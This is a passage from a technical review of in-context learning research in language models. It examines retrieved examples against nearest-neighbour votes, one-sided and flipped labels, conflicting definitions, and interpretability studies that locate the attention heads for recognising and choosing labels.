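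The tendency to give the first label is also hard to reconcile with other findings. *Calibrate Before Use* found that GPT-3 favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and Kossen and colleagues found that models followed whichever rule had appeared most recently. Zhao and colleagues tested the first-label tendency on deliberately dissimilar examples that each had a different label, and position may affect the answer differently with such examples.

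### A vote among the neighbours

If retrieval helps because similar texts have the right labels, a program with no language model should do nearly as well. The simplest such program is a *nearest-neighbour* classifier, which retrieves the most similar labelled texts and gives the new text their most common label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* compared this method with language models given the same retrieved texts in their prompts.

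The comparison used three collections of political texts. Manifesto contains sentences from party programmes, with 49 labels for their policy positions. BFRS contains short reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 labels. CCC contains news articles about protests in the United States, with five labels in use. Prompts contained 8 examples for Manifesto, 20 for BFRS and 10 for CCC, along with definitions of the labels. The version of Mistral 7B was the one Long and colleagues had used.

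The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, giving more weight to common ones.

| Model and dataset | No examples | Random | Retrieved | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Manifesto | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Mistral 7B, BFRS | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B, CCC | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Manifesto | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
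| Llama 3.3 70B, BFRS | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CCC | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.649 |

Random examples did worse than retrieved ones in every row, and the paper's statement that they reduce F1 refers to this comparison. Compared with no examples, random ones clearly helped both models on BFRS, made little difference on Manifesto and hurt performance on CCC.

The share of the improvement that the vote recovers is its own improvement over the model without examples, divided by the improvement from retrieval. For Mistral on Manifesto, this is

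$$\frac{0.515 - 0.404}{0.551 - 0.404} = \frac{0.111}{0.147} \approx 0.75.$$

The researchers report a ratio of 74 to 93 per cent for Mistral on Manifesto and BFRS, counting both development and test texts. They leave out CCC because its gain is too small for a stable ratio. They conclude that the neighbours' labels provide much of the signal and the language model adds less.

This conclusion depends a good deal on the model. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives only about 35 per cent on the Manifesto test texts and 55 per cent on BFRS. The vote's score is the same for both models, but the larger model does better without examples and gains more from reading them. Without the definitions, it scored 0.610 on Manifesto with retrieved examples, almost 0.1 above the vote. A current model would probably exceed the vote by more.

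A similar score also doesn't prove that the model is taking a vote among the examples' labels. It could work out the category boundaries from the examples and often reach the same answer. The researchers found that changing the labels on retrieved examples redirects the models' answers, which shows that the models use those labels but not that they simply count them.

A sentence from the programme of Plaid Cymru, a Welsh political party, shows how retrieval can go wrong: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." All eight retrieved examples mentioned the party or its aims for Wales, but they had six different labels between them. The correct label, market regulation, appeared only once, in fourth place. Mistral's answer was economic growth, the label of the nearest example. A vote among the eight examples would also have been wrong, giving equality.

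To find out where the models improve on the vote, the researchers looked separately at texts whose neighbours all had the same label and at the quarter of texts where support for the top two labels was closest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the development texts.

| Dataset and neighbours | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, all agree | 83.1 | 89.2 | 93.8 |
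| Manifesto, closest contest | 47.6 | 49.2 | 28.9 |
| BFRS, all agree | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.7 |
| BFRS, closest contest | 58.4 | 63.4 | 49.3 |
| CCC, all agree | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| CCC, closest contest | 66.7 | 59.5 | 52.4 |

The models improve most on the neighbours' vote when the neighbours disagree. This is partly inevitable, since a vote that is right 94 or 98 per cent of the time leaves little to improve, and a vote between two evenly supported labels is close to a random choice. But the large gain on Manifesto, about 20 points, shows that the models use the content of the text or the definitions to settle close cases. On the same dataset, when the neighbours all agreed, their vote was more accurate than the models.

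Part of the benefit on Manifesto comes from examples by the same party. When the researchers excluded examples from the same programme as the test sentence, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, which removed nearly half the gain from retrieval. Retrieval may therefore help less with documents from a new source. Retrieval also favours common classes, because rare ones seldom appear among the neighbours. On CCC, only 12 per cent of the development articles in the "demonstration" category had a neighbour with that label. When every class counted equally, retrieved examples lowered Llama's test score on CCC from 0.480 to 0.411.

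The researchers also tried retrieving two examples from every category, so that the prompt covered every label, but this mostly did worse than taking the nearest examples from any category. On Manifesto, Mistral scored 0.513 with 98 examples spread over the categories and 0.551 with the 8 nearest. Examples from every category seem unnecessary when the prompt gives the labels in some other way, such as a list. Adding a list reduced the share of Mistral's answers on Manifesto that did not match a permitted label from 16 per cent to 5 per cent.

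### Eight identical labels

When all the retrieved examples have the same label, that label is usually right, but the agreement can also mislead a model. Liu tested an extreme case on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model had to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". All eight examples had the label "cat", and every test item described a dog.

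Accuracy was 0 or 1 per cent for five of the models and 12 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. With four examples of each label, the six models scored 51 to 86 per cent. Accuracy collapsed similarly with labels for sentiment, temperature and size. In the checks that Liu reports, the models scored 90 to 100 per cent on the animal task without examples, so they could already do it.

The effect is real, but it would look smaller in ordinary use, because Liu counted only items whose correct label was missing from the examples. A model that always answers "cat" scores 0 per cent on those items and 50 per cent on a balanced test. The results show how strongly labels can influence a base model, but the test sets were very easy and had only 20 to 100 items per model, so the results do not give a typical error rate for a real classification task.

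One can also object that always answering "cat" is a fair response. If the two classes are equally common, eight examples drawn at random will all have the label "cat" only one time in 256. A reader could reasonably suspect that the answer is always "cat", and Liu accepts that, under the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues, uniform labels are strong evidence for a constant answer.

This objection explains the result with eight identical labels better than the results with mixed labels. When seven of the eight labels were "cat", a constant answer no longer fit all the examples, yet the largest model, Qwen3 8B, got only 42 per cent of the dogs right. In one test, a single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent when it came at the end of the prompt but had no effect at the beginning, although the evidence for a constant answer was equally weak in both prompts.

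Liu recommends ending a prompt with one correctly labelled example of a different class. The experiment doesn't show that this works as a general defence. It measured accuracy only on dogs, so a model that switched from always answering "cat" to always answering "dog" would also score 100 per cent.

When every label was "foo", the models gave "foo" a probability above 92 per cent, and varied nonsense labels also left almost no probability for "dog". Liu draws the broader conclusion that a model treats the labels in its examples as the complete list of possible answers. But neither prompt contains much to suggest that the answer should be a real word.

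In a version with real words, Liu left out only one class, giving three models examples labelled "cat", "bird" and "fish" and then asking about dogs. Pythia 1B almost never answered correctly, but Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B were right 44 and 46 per cent of the time and gave "dog" an average probability of 0.35 and 0.41, respectively. When the examples included all four labels, these two models were right 78 and 92 per cent of the time. They were clearly not limited to the labels in the prompt, and could extend a meaningful set of animals to include one missing from the examples.

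Instruction-tuned models seem less vulnerable to one-sided labels, at least when the prompt explains the task. Long and colleagues found that accuracy on SST-2 was between 66 and 89 per cent with five random examples from the wrong class. Their prompts named the task and had fewer examples than Liu's, so the comparison with Liu's base models isn't exact. When Liu tested two instruction-tuned models without the chat layout used in their training, they behaved much like the base models. With the chat layout, the gap between balanced and identical labels shrank to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, by a different measure, did better with identical labels than with balanced ones.

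### One example in an entailment task

A prompt with a single example is always one-sided. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested this case on five instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. It named the labels in the prompts, used candidate scoring, and drew ten sets of examples for each setting.

One dataset, MNLI, has three equally common classes: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To see how an example shifts a model's preferences, the researchers compared how often the model predicted each label with how often the label was correct:

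$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left|\hat{p}(y) - p(y)\right|.$$

This distance is 0 if the proportions match and 2/3 if a model always gives the same one of three equally common labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.141 without examples, 0.007 after one entailment example and 0.296 after one neutral example. The entailment example also raised macro-F1 from 0.634 to 0.686. It probably corrected an existing label bias, since a model can hardly learn the difference between three classes from one example. For Llama 3.2 3B, a neutral example raised the distance to 0.607, so the model gave the same answer almost every time.

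The researchers suggest that entailment examples are more informative than others. Label bias seems a simpler explanation. The best example would then depend on which label a model neglects, which would fit the differences between models. The example's label made no significant difference for Mistral on any of the three datasets, and even for Llama 3.1 the advantage of entailment examples was not significant on SciTail, a dataset of science questions.

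Phi-4-mini's predictions on MNLI collapsed into a single class after one example. Its performance remained poor with three examples, even though these covered every class, and with five. With 15 examples, its macro-F1 rose to 0.806, compared with 0.508 without examples. Llama 3.1 did best with one example on all three datasets, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15, though it gained only 1 to 2.4 points over no examples.

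The researchers conclude that a few examples are often enough. Their results support this for some models, but 10 or 15 examples gave the best score in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of several prompt settings using the same texts they measured the improvement on.

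## Whether examples can override the meaning of label words

In an ordinary prompt, the examples use label words with their usual meanings, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the examples or on those meanings. Flipping the labels in the examples makes the two conflict.

Researchers usually flip only the labels in the examples and score the answers against the correct ones. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy with correct labels in the examples and $f$ its accuracy with flipped ones. With two classes and no invalid answers, a model that ignores the flip has $f = a$, and one that follows it perfectly has $f = 1 - a$. How far a model has moved from the first to the second is

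$$\text{reversal} = \frac{a - f}{2a - 1}.$$

This measure is 0 if flipping the labels changes nothing and 1 if it reverses every answer. It is unreliable when $a$ is close to 0.5. A model that scores 52 per cent with correct labels would score 48 per cent after a perfect reversal, and a typical test set is too small to detect that difference.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reported the best-known experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-class datasets, with 16 examples per class and 100 test texts per dataset. They tested models from five families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters).

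The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent when all the labels in the examples were flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7 per cent, so the actual drop was about 84 per cent of the drop from a full reversal. Accuracy for the PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent. The small models lost little accuracy and often stayed above 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of label words emerges only in large models.

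The evidence that size is responsible is weaker than this suggests. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, never fell significantly below chance, and the researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several other models, so the researchers assumed how they ranked by size. Even with correct labels, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on entailment and Quora question pairs, so those two tasks could not show whether it would reverse its answers.

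One dataset, on whether a sentence is subjective or objective, doesn't fit the pattern. Flipped labels lowered accuracy on it for every model, even the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the models had learned the meaning of "subjective" less well than that of "positive", so the examples had less to override.

The same study also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Models almost always followed the examples better with these arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. The largest gap was 74 percentage points, for text-curie-001 on film reviews. In a related test with "foo" and "bar", this model scored 94 per cent, so with flipped labels it probably followed the examples only about 20 per cent of the time. It could evidently learn which label went with favourable reviews, but it rarely applied such a pairing when the meaning of the label words contradicted it.

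In the PaLM family, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher than the base version with arbitrary labels, so it was better at learning to pair inputs with labels. But with flipped labels, no tuned version fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the use of word meanings more than it strengthens learning from examples. This can't be true of instruction tuning in general, because text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels closely, belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models.

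### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar tested flipped labels on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that examples cannot override label meanings at this size. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and dataset. The rate is

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y^* \;\text{and}\; \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\big),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the correct label and $\phi(y^*)$ is the label that replaces it in the flipped examples. Since $\phi$ always changes the label, no answer can equal both. For a favourable review, the answer would have to be "positive" and "negative" at once. The rate is zero for a model that ignores the examples, for one that follows them perfectly and for one that answers at random, so it provides no evidence about any of them.

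With eight flipped examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers agreed with the flipped labels, $P(\hat{y} = \phi(y^*))$, on 52.6 per cent of reviews in SST-2 and 51.6 per cent in IMDB, another collection of film reviews. Across each test set, its answers were split about evenly between the original and flipped mappings. Without examples, it gave the opposite of the correct label on about 10 per cent of the SST-2 reviews, so the flipped examples had a large effect.

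An even split could arise if the model followed the flipped rule for some reviews and the usual one for others, or if it gave nearly every review the same label. It could also arise if different sets of examples produced opposite results that cancelled out in the average. Krishna Kumar doesn't report how often each label appeared, so the averages aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

The next table covers all eight models on SST-2. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of answers that matched the flipped labels after one, four and eight examples, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column gives the value of the reversal formula for eight examples.

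| Model | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0 | 26.5 | 33.1 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9 | 32.0 | 44.2 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7 | 19.3 | 39.1 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 21.5 | 33.6 | 62.6 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.4 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 0.53 |
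| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 27.0 | 37.0 | 0.35 |

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped labels more often than the usual meanings. Always giving the same answer wouldn't explain this, because the two classes are about equally common and that strategy would score close to 50 per cent. Agreement with the flipped labels was still rising between four and eight examples for every model, so the experiment used too few examples to show what these models can't do. Model size explains little, since Gemma 3 4B followed the flipped labels less than Gemma 3 1B did.

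Agreement with the flipped labels can also be misleading when one class is more common. On the news sentences of MRPC, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with the flipped labels about 65 per cent of the time after eight examples. This may not mean that the examples overrode the meaning of the label words, because answering "DIFFERENT" for every pair would match the flipped labels about two-thirds of the time, and the same model apparently gave that answer for nearly every pair after a single correct example.

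With more than two classes, models often followed neither the original mapping nor the new one. The study shifted each of the four AG News topic labels by one place, so that "sports" replaced "world", "business" replaced "sports" and so on. After eight such examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the correct label for 43.9 per cent of the stories, the shifted label for 20.8 per cent and one of the other two topics for 35.3 per cent. The conclusion that models failed to learn the new mapping seems right here, at least for eight examples, which show each topic only about twice.

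### Flipped labels in longer prompts

When Kossen and colleagues gave models as many flipped examples as would fit in the prompt, accuracy against the flipped labels rose significantly above chance. They dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions in response to flipped labels. But the models were still much less certain than with the usual labels. On SST-2, flipping the labels raised the average entropy of predictions by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter version. For comparison, a prediction split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33.

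Larger models were not always less affected by flipped labels. On AG News, where the maximum entropy is 1.39, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.75 for the smallest LLaMA-2 and by 1.00 for the largest. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped in short prompts but made no difference in longer ones. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't overcome what a model learned in training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a plateau in prompts of limited length, though the models were clearly less certain when the labels were flipped.

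Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested up to 128 examples on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The task was to classify financial news sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels rotated. The model did adopt the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it needed to imitate a personality in the study's other tasks. For a prompt with $N$ examples, their theory gives the odds of the new mapping as

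$$\ln \frac{p(\text{new mapping})}{p(\text{usual mapping})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial preference, which is negative if it favours the usual meanings, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. With the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the new mapping is 4 per cent after 8 examples, 42 per cent after 32 and 88 per cent after 64. A test with 8 examples could therefore miss a change that happens between 32 and 64.

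The theory fits the financial sentences closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual probabilities. The researchers also varied the strength of a vector that they added to the model's internal activations, and they tested the theory on strengths it had not been fitted to. They did not test whether results from short prompts predict results from longer ones, so the correlation is weaker evidence about long prompts than it seems.

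The rotated-label task comes from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study of prompts with example counts reaching the hundreds or higher. In later papers, Liu cites it as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. Both conclusions could be true if the number of examples needed depends on the model.

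*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) used a more practical task, in which models had to detect illicit promotions, such as advertisements for drugs, gambling and forged documents, in Twitter posts and text from search results. The study tested Mistral 7B with the original labels "benign" and "illicit", with those labels swapped, and with symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 examples, the original labels worked best. From about 32 examples, the swapped labels and the symbols worked as well or slightly better.

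This fits the earlier results for the same family of models. Mistral 7B's answers matched flipped sentiment labels only 39 per cent of the time after eight examples, but that was double the rate after four. The comparison is loose, because "benign" and "illicit" may have weaker associations than "positive" and "negative". Wu and colleagues had also found that examples similar to the text being classified worked best. If they used such examples here, the model could have done well partly by copying the label of the most similar one.

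In a second task, with 13 classes, Wu and colleagues found that the original labels did substantially better than symbols however many examples they gave. There are more than six billion ways to assign 13 symbols to 13 classes, and a prompt with 32 examples shows each class only two or three times. Words like "gambling" largely identify their classes before the model reads any examples.

Wu and colleagues also state that meaningful labels are essential, because the rate of false alarms rose from 8 to 42 per cent when the examples had no labels. This shows that Mistral needed labels, but the two-class results with symbols suggest that they didn't have to be meaningful.

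Two other experiments had different results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels from examples and improved with more examples. Some had only about 1.3 billion parameters, and some used a design that summarises earlier text as it reads instead of looking back at every token. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model judges whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Examples alone did very badly, and training on the flipped labels worked much better. This task may be harder than judging a short text because the model has to reason through the steps before it can exchange the labels.

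### When definitions and examples disagree

A prompt can also change what a label means by defining it. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this on its three collections of political texts by moving each written definition to a different label, so a text that fits the definition of a march might have to be labelled "rally". It tried ten such rearrangements, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage breakdown of Mistral 7B's answers.

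| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (protests) | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| BFRS (political violence) | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifesto (party programmes) | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

The model followed the new definitions 3 to 13 per cent of the time. On two of the datasets, its most common response was neither the new label nor the original one, so the rearrangement seems to have disrupted its classification more than it revealed a fixed reliance on the label names. Llama 3.3 70B was tested on 200 texts per dataset with a single rearrangement. It followed the new definitions about a quarter of the time on CCC and BFRS and never on Manifesto.

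The researchers then added retrieved examples and varied the definitions and the example labels independently. Here they exchanged only one pair of labels per dataset, such as "protest" and "rally". The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts. In the first two columns of scores, the new mapping counts as correct. The last column gives the usual score, with no labels exchanged.

| Model and dataset | New definitions, original example labels | New definitions, matching example labels | Nothing exchanged |
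|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Manifesto | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B, CCC | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral 7B, BFRS | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Manifesto | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CCC | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, BFRS | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |

Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised F1 by 0.114 to 0.401. The smallest gains were on Manifesto, where only about 18 per cent of the texts belonged to the two swapped categories, so most answers didn't depend on the swap. When the researchers gave every definition a different label, Mistral's F1 under the new mapping was at most 0.025 with the original example labels and between 0.485 and 0.704 with example labels that matched the new definitions. Examples can therefore override the usual meaning of label names quite well when the definitions support them.

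Definitions can also keep a model to the original meanings. When only the example labels were swapped and the prompt had no definitions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 71 per cent of its relevant answers on Manifesto and 69 per cent on CCC. Adding the original definitions reduced these shares to 9 and 20 per cent. On BFRS, the share fell only from 89 to 79 per cent. The prompts with definitions also named the labels, which the other prompts did not, so the definitions may not account for the whole reduction.

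To isolate the effect of the names, the researchers replaced the familiar category names with neutral identifiers, while the original example labels still conflicted with the new definitions. On CCC, Mistral's F1 under the new mapping rose from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. Words like "rally" had evidently kept the models from applying the new definitions. On BFRS the scores rose by only about 0.03, so the conflicting example labels were probably the main obstacle there.

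### What flipped labels imply for ordinary prompts

A model that doesn't reverse its answers when the example labels are flipped may still benefit from correct examples. Suppose that examples shift the log odds of whichever label they support by 1.5. If a model gives the right label for an easy review a probability of 95 per cent, examples with flipped labels reduce this to 81 per cent, and the answer stays the same. For an unclear review, the model might start at 27 per cent for the right label. Correct examples raise this to 62 per cent, which turns a wrong answer into a right one. In a test of flipped labels on easy reviews, the examples would appear to have no effect, although they shift the log odds by the same amount in both cases.

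Flipped examples may have a weaker effect than correct ones, since Kossen and colleagues found that models learned flipped labels more slowly than the usual labels or arbitrary ones. An instruction-tuned model might also treat flipped labels as the user's mistakes. In either case, a model's failure to reverse its predictions would be even weaker evidence about prompts with correct labels.

A successful reversal shows that the model can use the pairing of texts and labels, but it doesn't show that correct examples would make the model any better at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A model that can already tell them apart only has to learn which label goes with which kind of review, as with arbitrary labels.

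A reversal also doesn't show how much harm a few mistakes in the examples would do, because 32 flipped labels form a consistent rule, while one wrong label among 32 looks like an error. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* makes the same point about its own label exchanges, and adds that they test whether a model will use a new name for an old category, not whether it can learn a new boundary between categories. Excluding marches from "protest", for instance, would require a new boundary. The results with matching definitions and examples suggest relabelling old examples whenever a definition changes, but they don't establish how well a model would learn the narrower category.

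## Whether the contributions are separate inside the model

Researchers have mostly separated the contributions of examples by comparing models' answers, and the result can depend on how they score those answers. If the contributions are also separate inside the model, researchers should be able to damage one without affecting the others. Several groups have tried this on open models, whose internal activations anyone can read and change. They find distinct parts of the network for some contributions, but their divisions do not match Long and colleagues' division into label space, output format and discrimination.

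### How to test a part of the network

The models in these experiments are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to this vector. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It compares a *query* vector computed from the current token with a *key* vector from each token up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then copies the *value* vectors of those tokens to the current token in proportion to the weights. Components called MLPs process each token separately.

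At the end of the prompt, the model compares the residual stream with an output vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The residual stream is a sum, so the log odds between two labels are also a sum. Leaving aside a final rescaling,

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \sum_i c_i \cdot (w_a - w_b),$$

where $c_i$ is what component $i$ added. This gives each head's direct push towards one label, but a head can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers do.

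Researchers therefore intervene on the model's activations. *Ablation* replaces a head's output with zero or its average, to see what the model can no longer do. *Activation patching* runs two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream.

### Heads for recognising labels and heads for choosing one

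Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, searched for the attention heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. They define recognition as identifying which tokens are the candidate labels, a narrower definition than Pan and colleagues used, and learning as picking the right label from among them.

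The output vectors of the labels span a small space inside the much larger space of all possible outputs. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in this space:

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert.$$

Its learning score is the average push towards the correct label $y^*$ and away from the others, divided by that length:

$$\text{learning} = \frac{1}{\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'}).$$

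Suppose there are only three dimensions, with "positive" at (1, 0, 0), "negative" at (0, 1, 0) and everything unrelated to the labels in the third dimension. For a favourable review, four possible heads would score as follows.

| Head's output | Effect | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | raises both labels | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 4) | favours "positive" slightly | 1.41 | 1.41 |
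| (3, −3, 0) | favours "positive" strongly | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| (−3, −3, 1) | lowers both labels | 4.24 | 0 |

The scores distinguish a head that promotes both labels from one that only slightly favours "positive". But a head that strongly favours the correct label gets a high value on both scores, so a set of recognition heads may include some that also discriminate between labels. A head that suppresses both labels gets the same recognition score as one that promotes them, because the score is based on a length, which has no sign.

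Yang and colleagues computed the scores for six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven datasets, using eight demonstrations per prompt. They then ablated the top 3 per cent of heads of each kind, which is about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B. They measured accuracy and the share of predictions that matched a label in the prompt.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating the recognition heads reduced the share of predictions that were labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20, and accuracy collapsed too. Ablating the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent but the share of label predictions by only about 10. If these are percentage points, invalid answers can explain at most a third of the lost accuracy, and the rest comes from choosing the wrong label. This is good evidence that a model can lose much of its ability to choose between labels and still usually answer with one of them. The reverse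 is harder to show, because a model that rarely produces a label can't be accurate, however well it distinguishes the classes.

When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, ablating the learning heads barely changed accuracy. Either these heads depend on readable examples, or accuracy had already fallen so far that ablation could lower it little further. When the researchers replaced the labels with digits, ablating the recognition heads they had found with ordinary labels had little effect. This weakens the claim that recognition heads are much the same across tasks. But in the Llama models, ablating the recognition heads found on SST-2 drove accuracy close to zero on RTE, where the labels are "true" and "false". The heads seem to work for a range of ordinary label words, but not for every kind of label.

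Flipped labels could show whether the learning heads follow the examples or the usual meanings of the label words. Ablating these heads raised accuracy when the example labels were flipped, but Yang and colleagues do not make clear whether they counted the original or the flipped labels as correct. The heads had been following the flipped examples if the original labels counted as correct, and counteracting them if the flipped labels did.

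### Induction heads and steering

An *induction head* finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. In a prompt where every label follows a colon, an induction head at the final colon attends to the labels in the examples. Researchers have long considered induction heads important for in-context learning because ablating them greatly impairs it.

Yang and colleagues found that induction heads mostly serve recognition. The top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. Ablating them did much the same damage as ablating recognition heads. Some of this overlap follows from the definition, since the study identified induction heads by how much attention they gave to the example labels. But the two groups are not identical. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top induction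 heads were at layer 17 on average and the top recognition heads at layer 26.

For the steering test, the researchers averaged each head's output over 50 prompts with examples and summed the averages for the top 3 per cent of heads. They then put the resulting vector into the residual stream halfway through the model on zero-shot prompts. The vector from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with examples in the prompt. The vector from learning heads helped less, except in the two Qwen models, where it did equally well.

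Yang and colleagues conclude that poor recognition is the main reason for poor zero-shot performance. That is true of their prompts, but several of them gave the model no way to recognise the labels. The zero-shot prompt for TREC was a question followed by "Type:", with no list of the six classes. Long and colleagues found that such a list provides much of the benefit of examples, so the vector may have supplied what a sentence listing the classes could have.

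When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, however, vectors from learning heads usually produced the reviews that GPT-4o rated highest. Recognising label words was less useful for this task because the answer did not have to be one of them.

### Working out an answer before putting it into words

In Llama 3 8B, the top learning heads, which distinguish between labels, were surprisingly early, at layer 17 on average. This was nine layers before the top recognition heads. The model apparently starts to favour the right label over the wrong one well before it favours the labels over all other words.

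Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) had proposed a similar order in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*. They argue that a model first infers an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then verbalizes it in the words the examples use.

To test this, they ran a model on two entailment prompts with different test items. The first prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and the second used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. They picked pairs where the model answered "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second. An answer of "cat" would mean that the copy had transferred the inferred answer and the second prompt had supplied the word for it.

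In Gemma 7B, the result depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 17, the model mostly still answered "dog", so the copied activations did not yet contain a usable answer.
- From layer 18 to layer 20, it answered "cat" at least 70 per cent of the time in nearly all settings.
- From layer 21 onwards, it increasingly answered "true", which suggests that the answer was already in words when the researchers copied it.

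They found the same pattern in three other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and on sentiment and news topics.

Another explanation is that the copied activations contained only the text of the test item, which the second model run classified afresh. To address this, Tao and colleagues gave the two prompts different tasks with the same label words. The second run still gave the answer to the source prompt's task more often than chance in all but one setting, though less consistently than before. They concentrated on settings where the model already classified at least 70 per cent of items correctly, so the results describe successful in-context learning and are less informative about why it fails.

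On AG News, models patched in the middle layers sometimes answered "science" or "technology" when the label was "sci/tech", and "politics" for stories that belonged under "world". These errors suggest that some answers outside the label space, such as "Politics" in the experiments of Long and colleagues, may come from a model that has identified the right class internally but not found the permitted word for it. Neither study tested this on ordinary replies.

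### When every example has the same label

Inference followed by verbalization may also explain why eight examples labelled "cat" make a base model call a dog a cat. Liu used the *logit lens*, which compares the residual stream at a middle layer with the output vectors as if that layer were the last. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly every description of a dog at layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

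The evidence for the middle layers is weaker than it seems, because the accuracy figures cover only descriptions of dogs. A readout that favoured "dog" for any text at those layers would also be right every time. Liu points out that the readout is the same with identical and with balanced labels, but that would also be true of a constant preference for "dog". Even with balanced labels, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent in the middle layers to 49 per cent. Running the same test on descriptions of cats would show whether the model had identified the animal.

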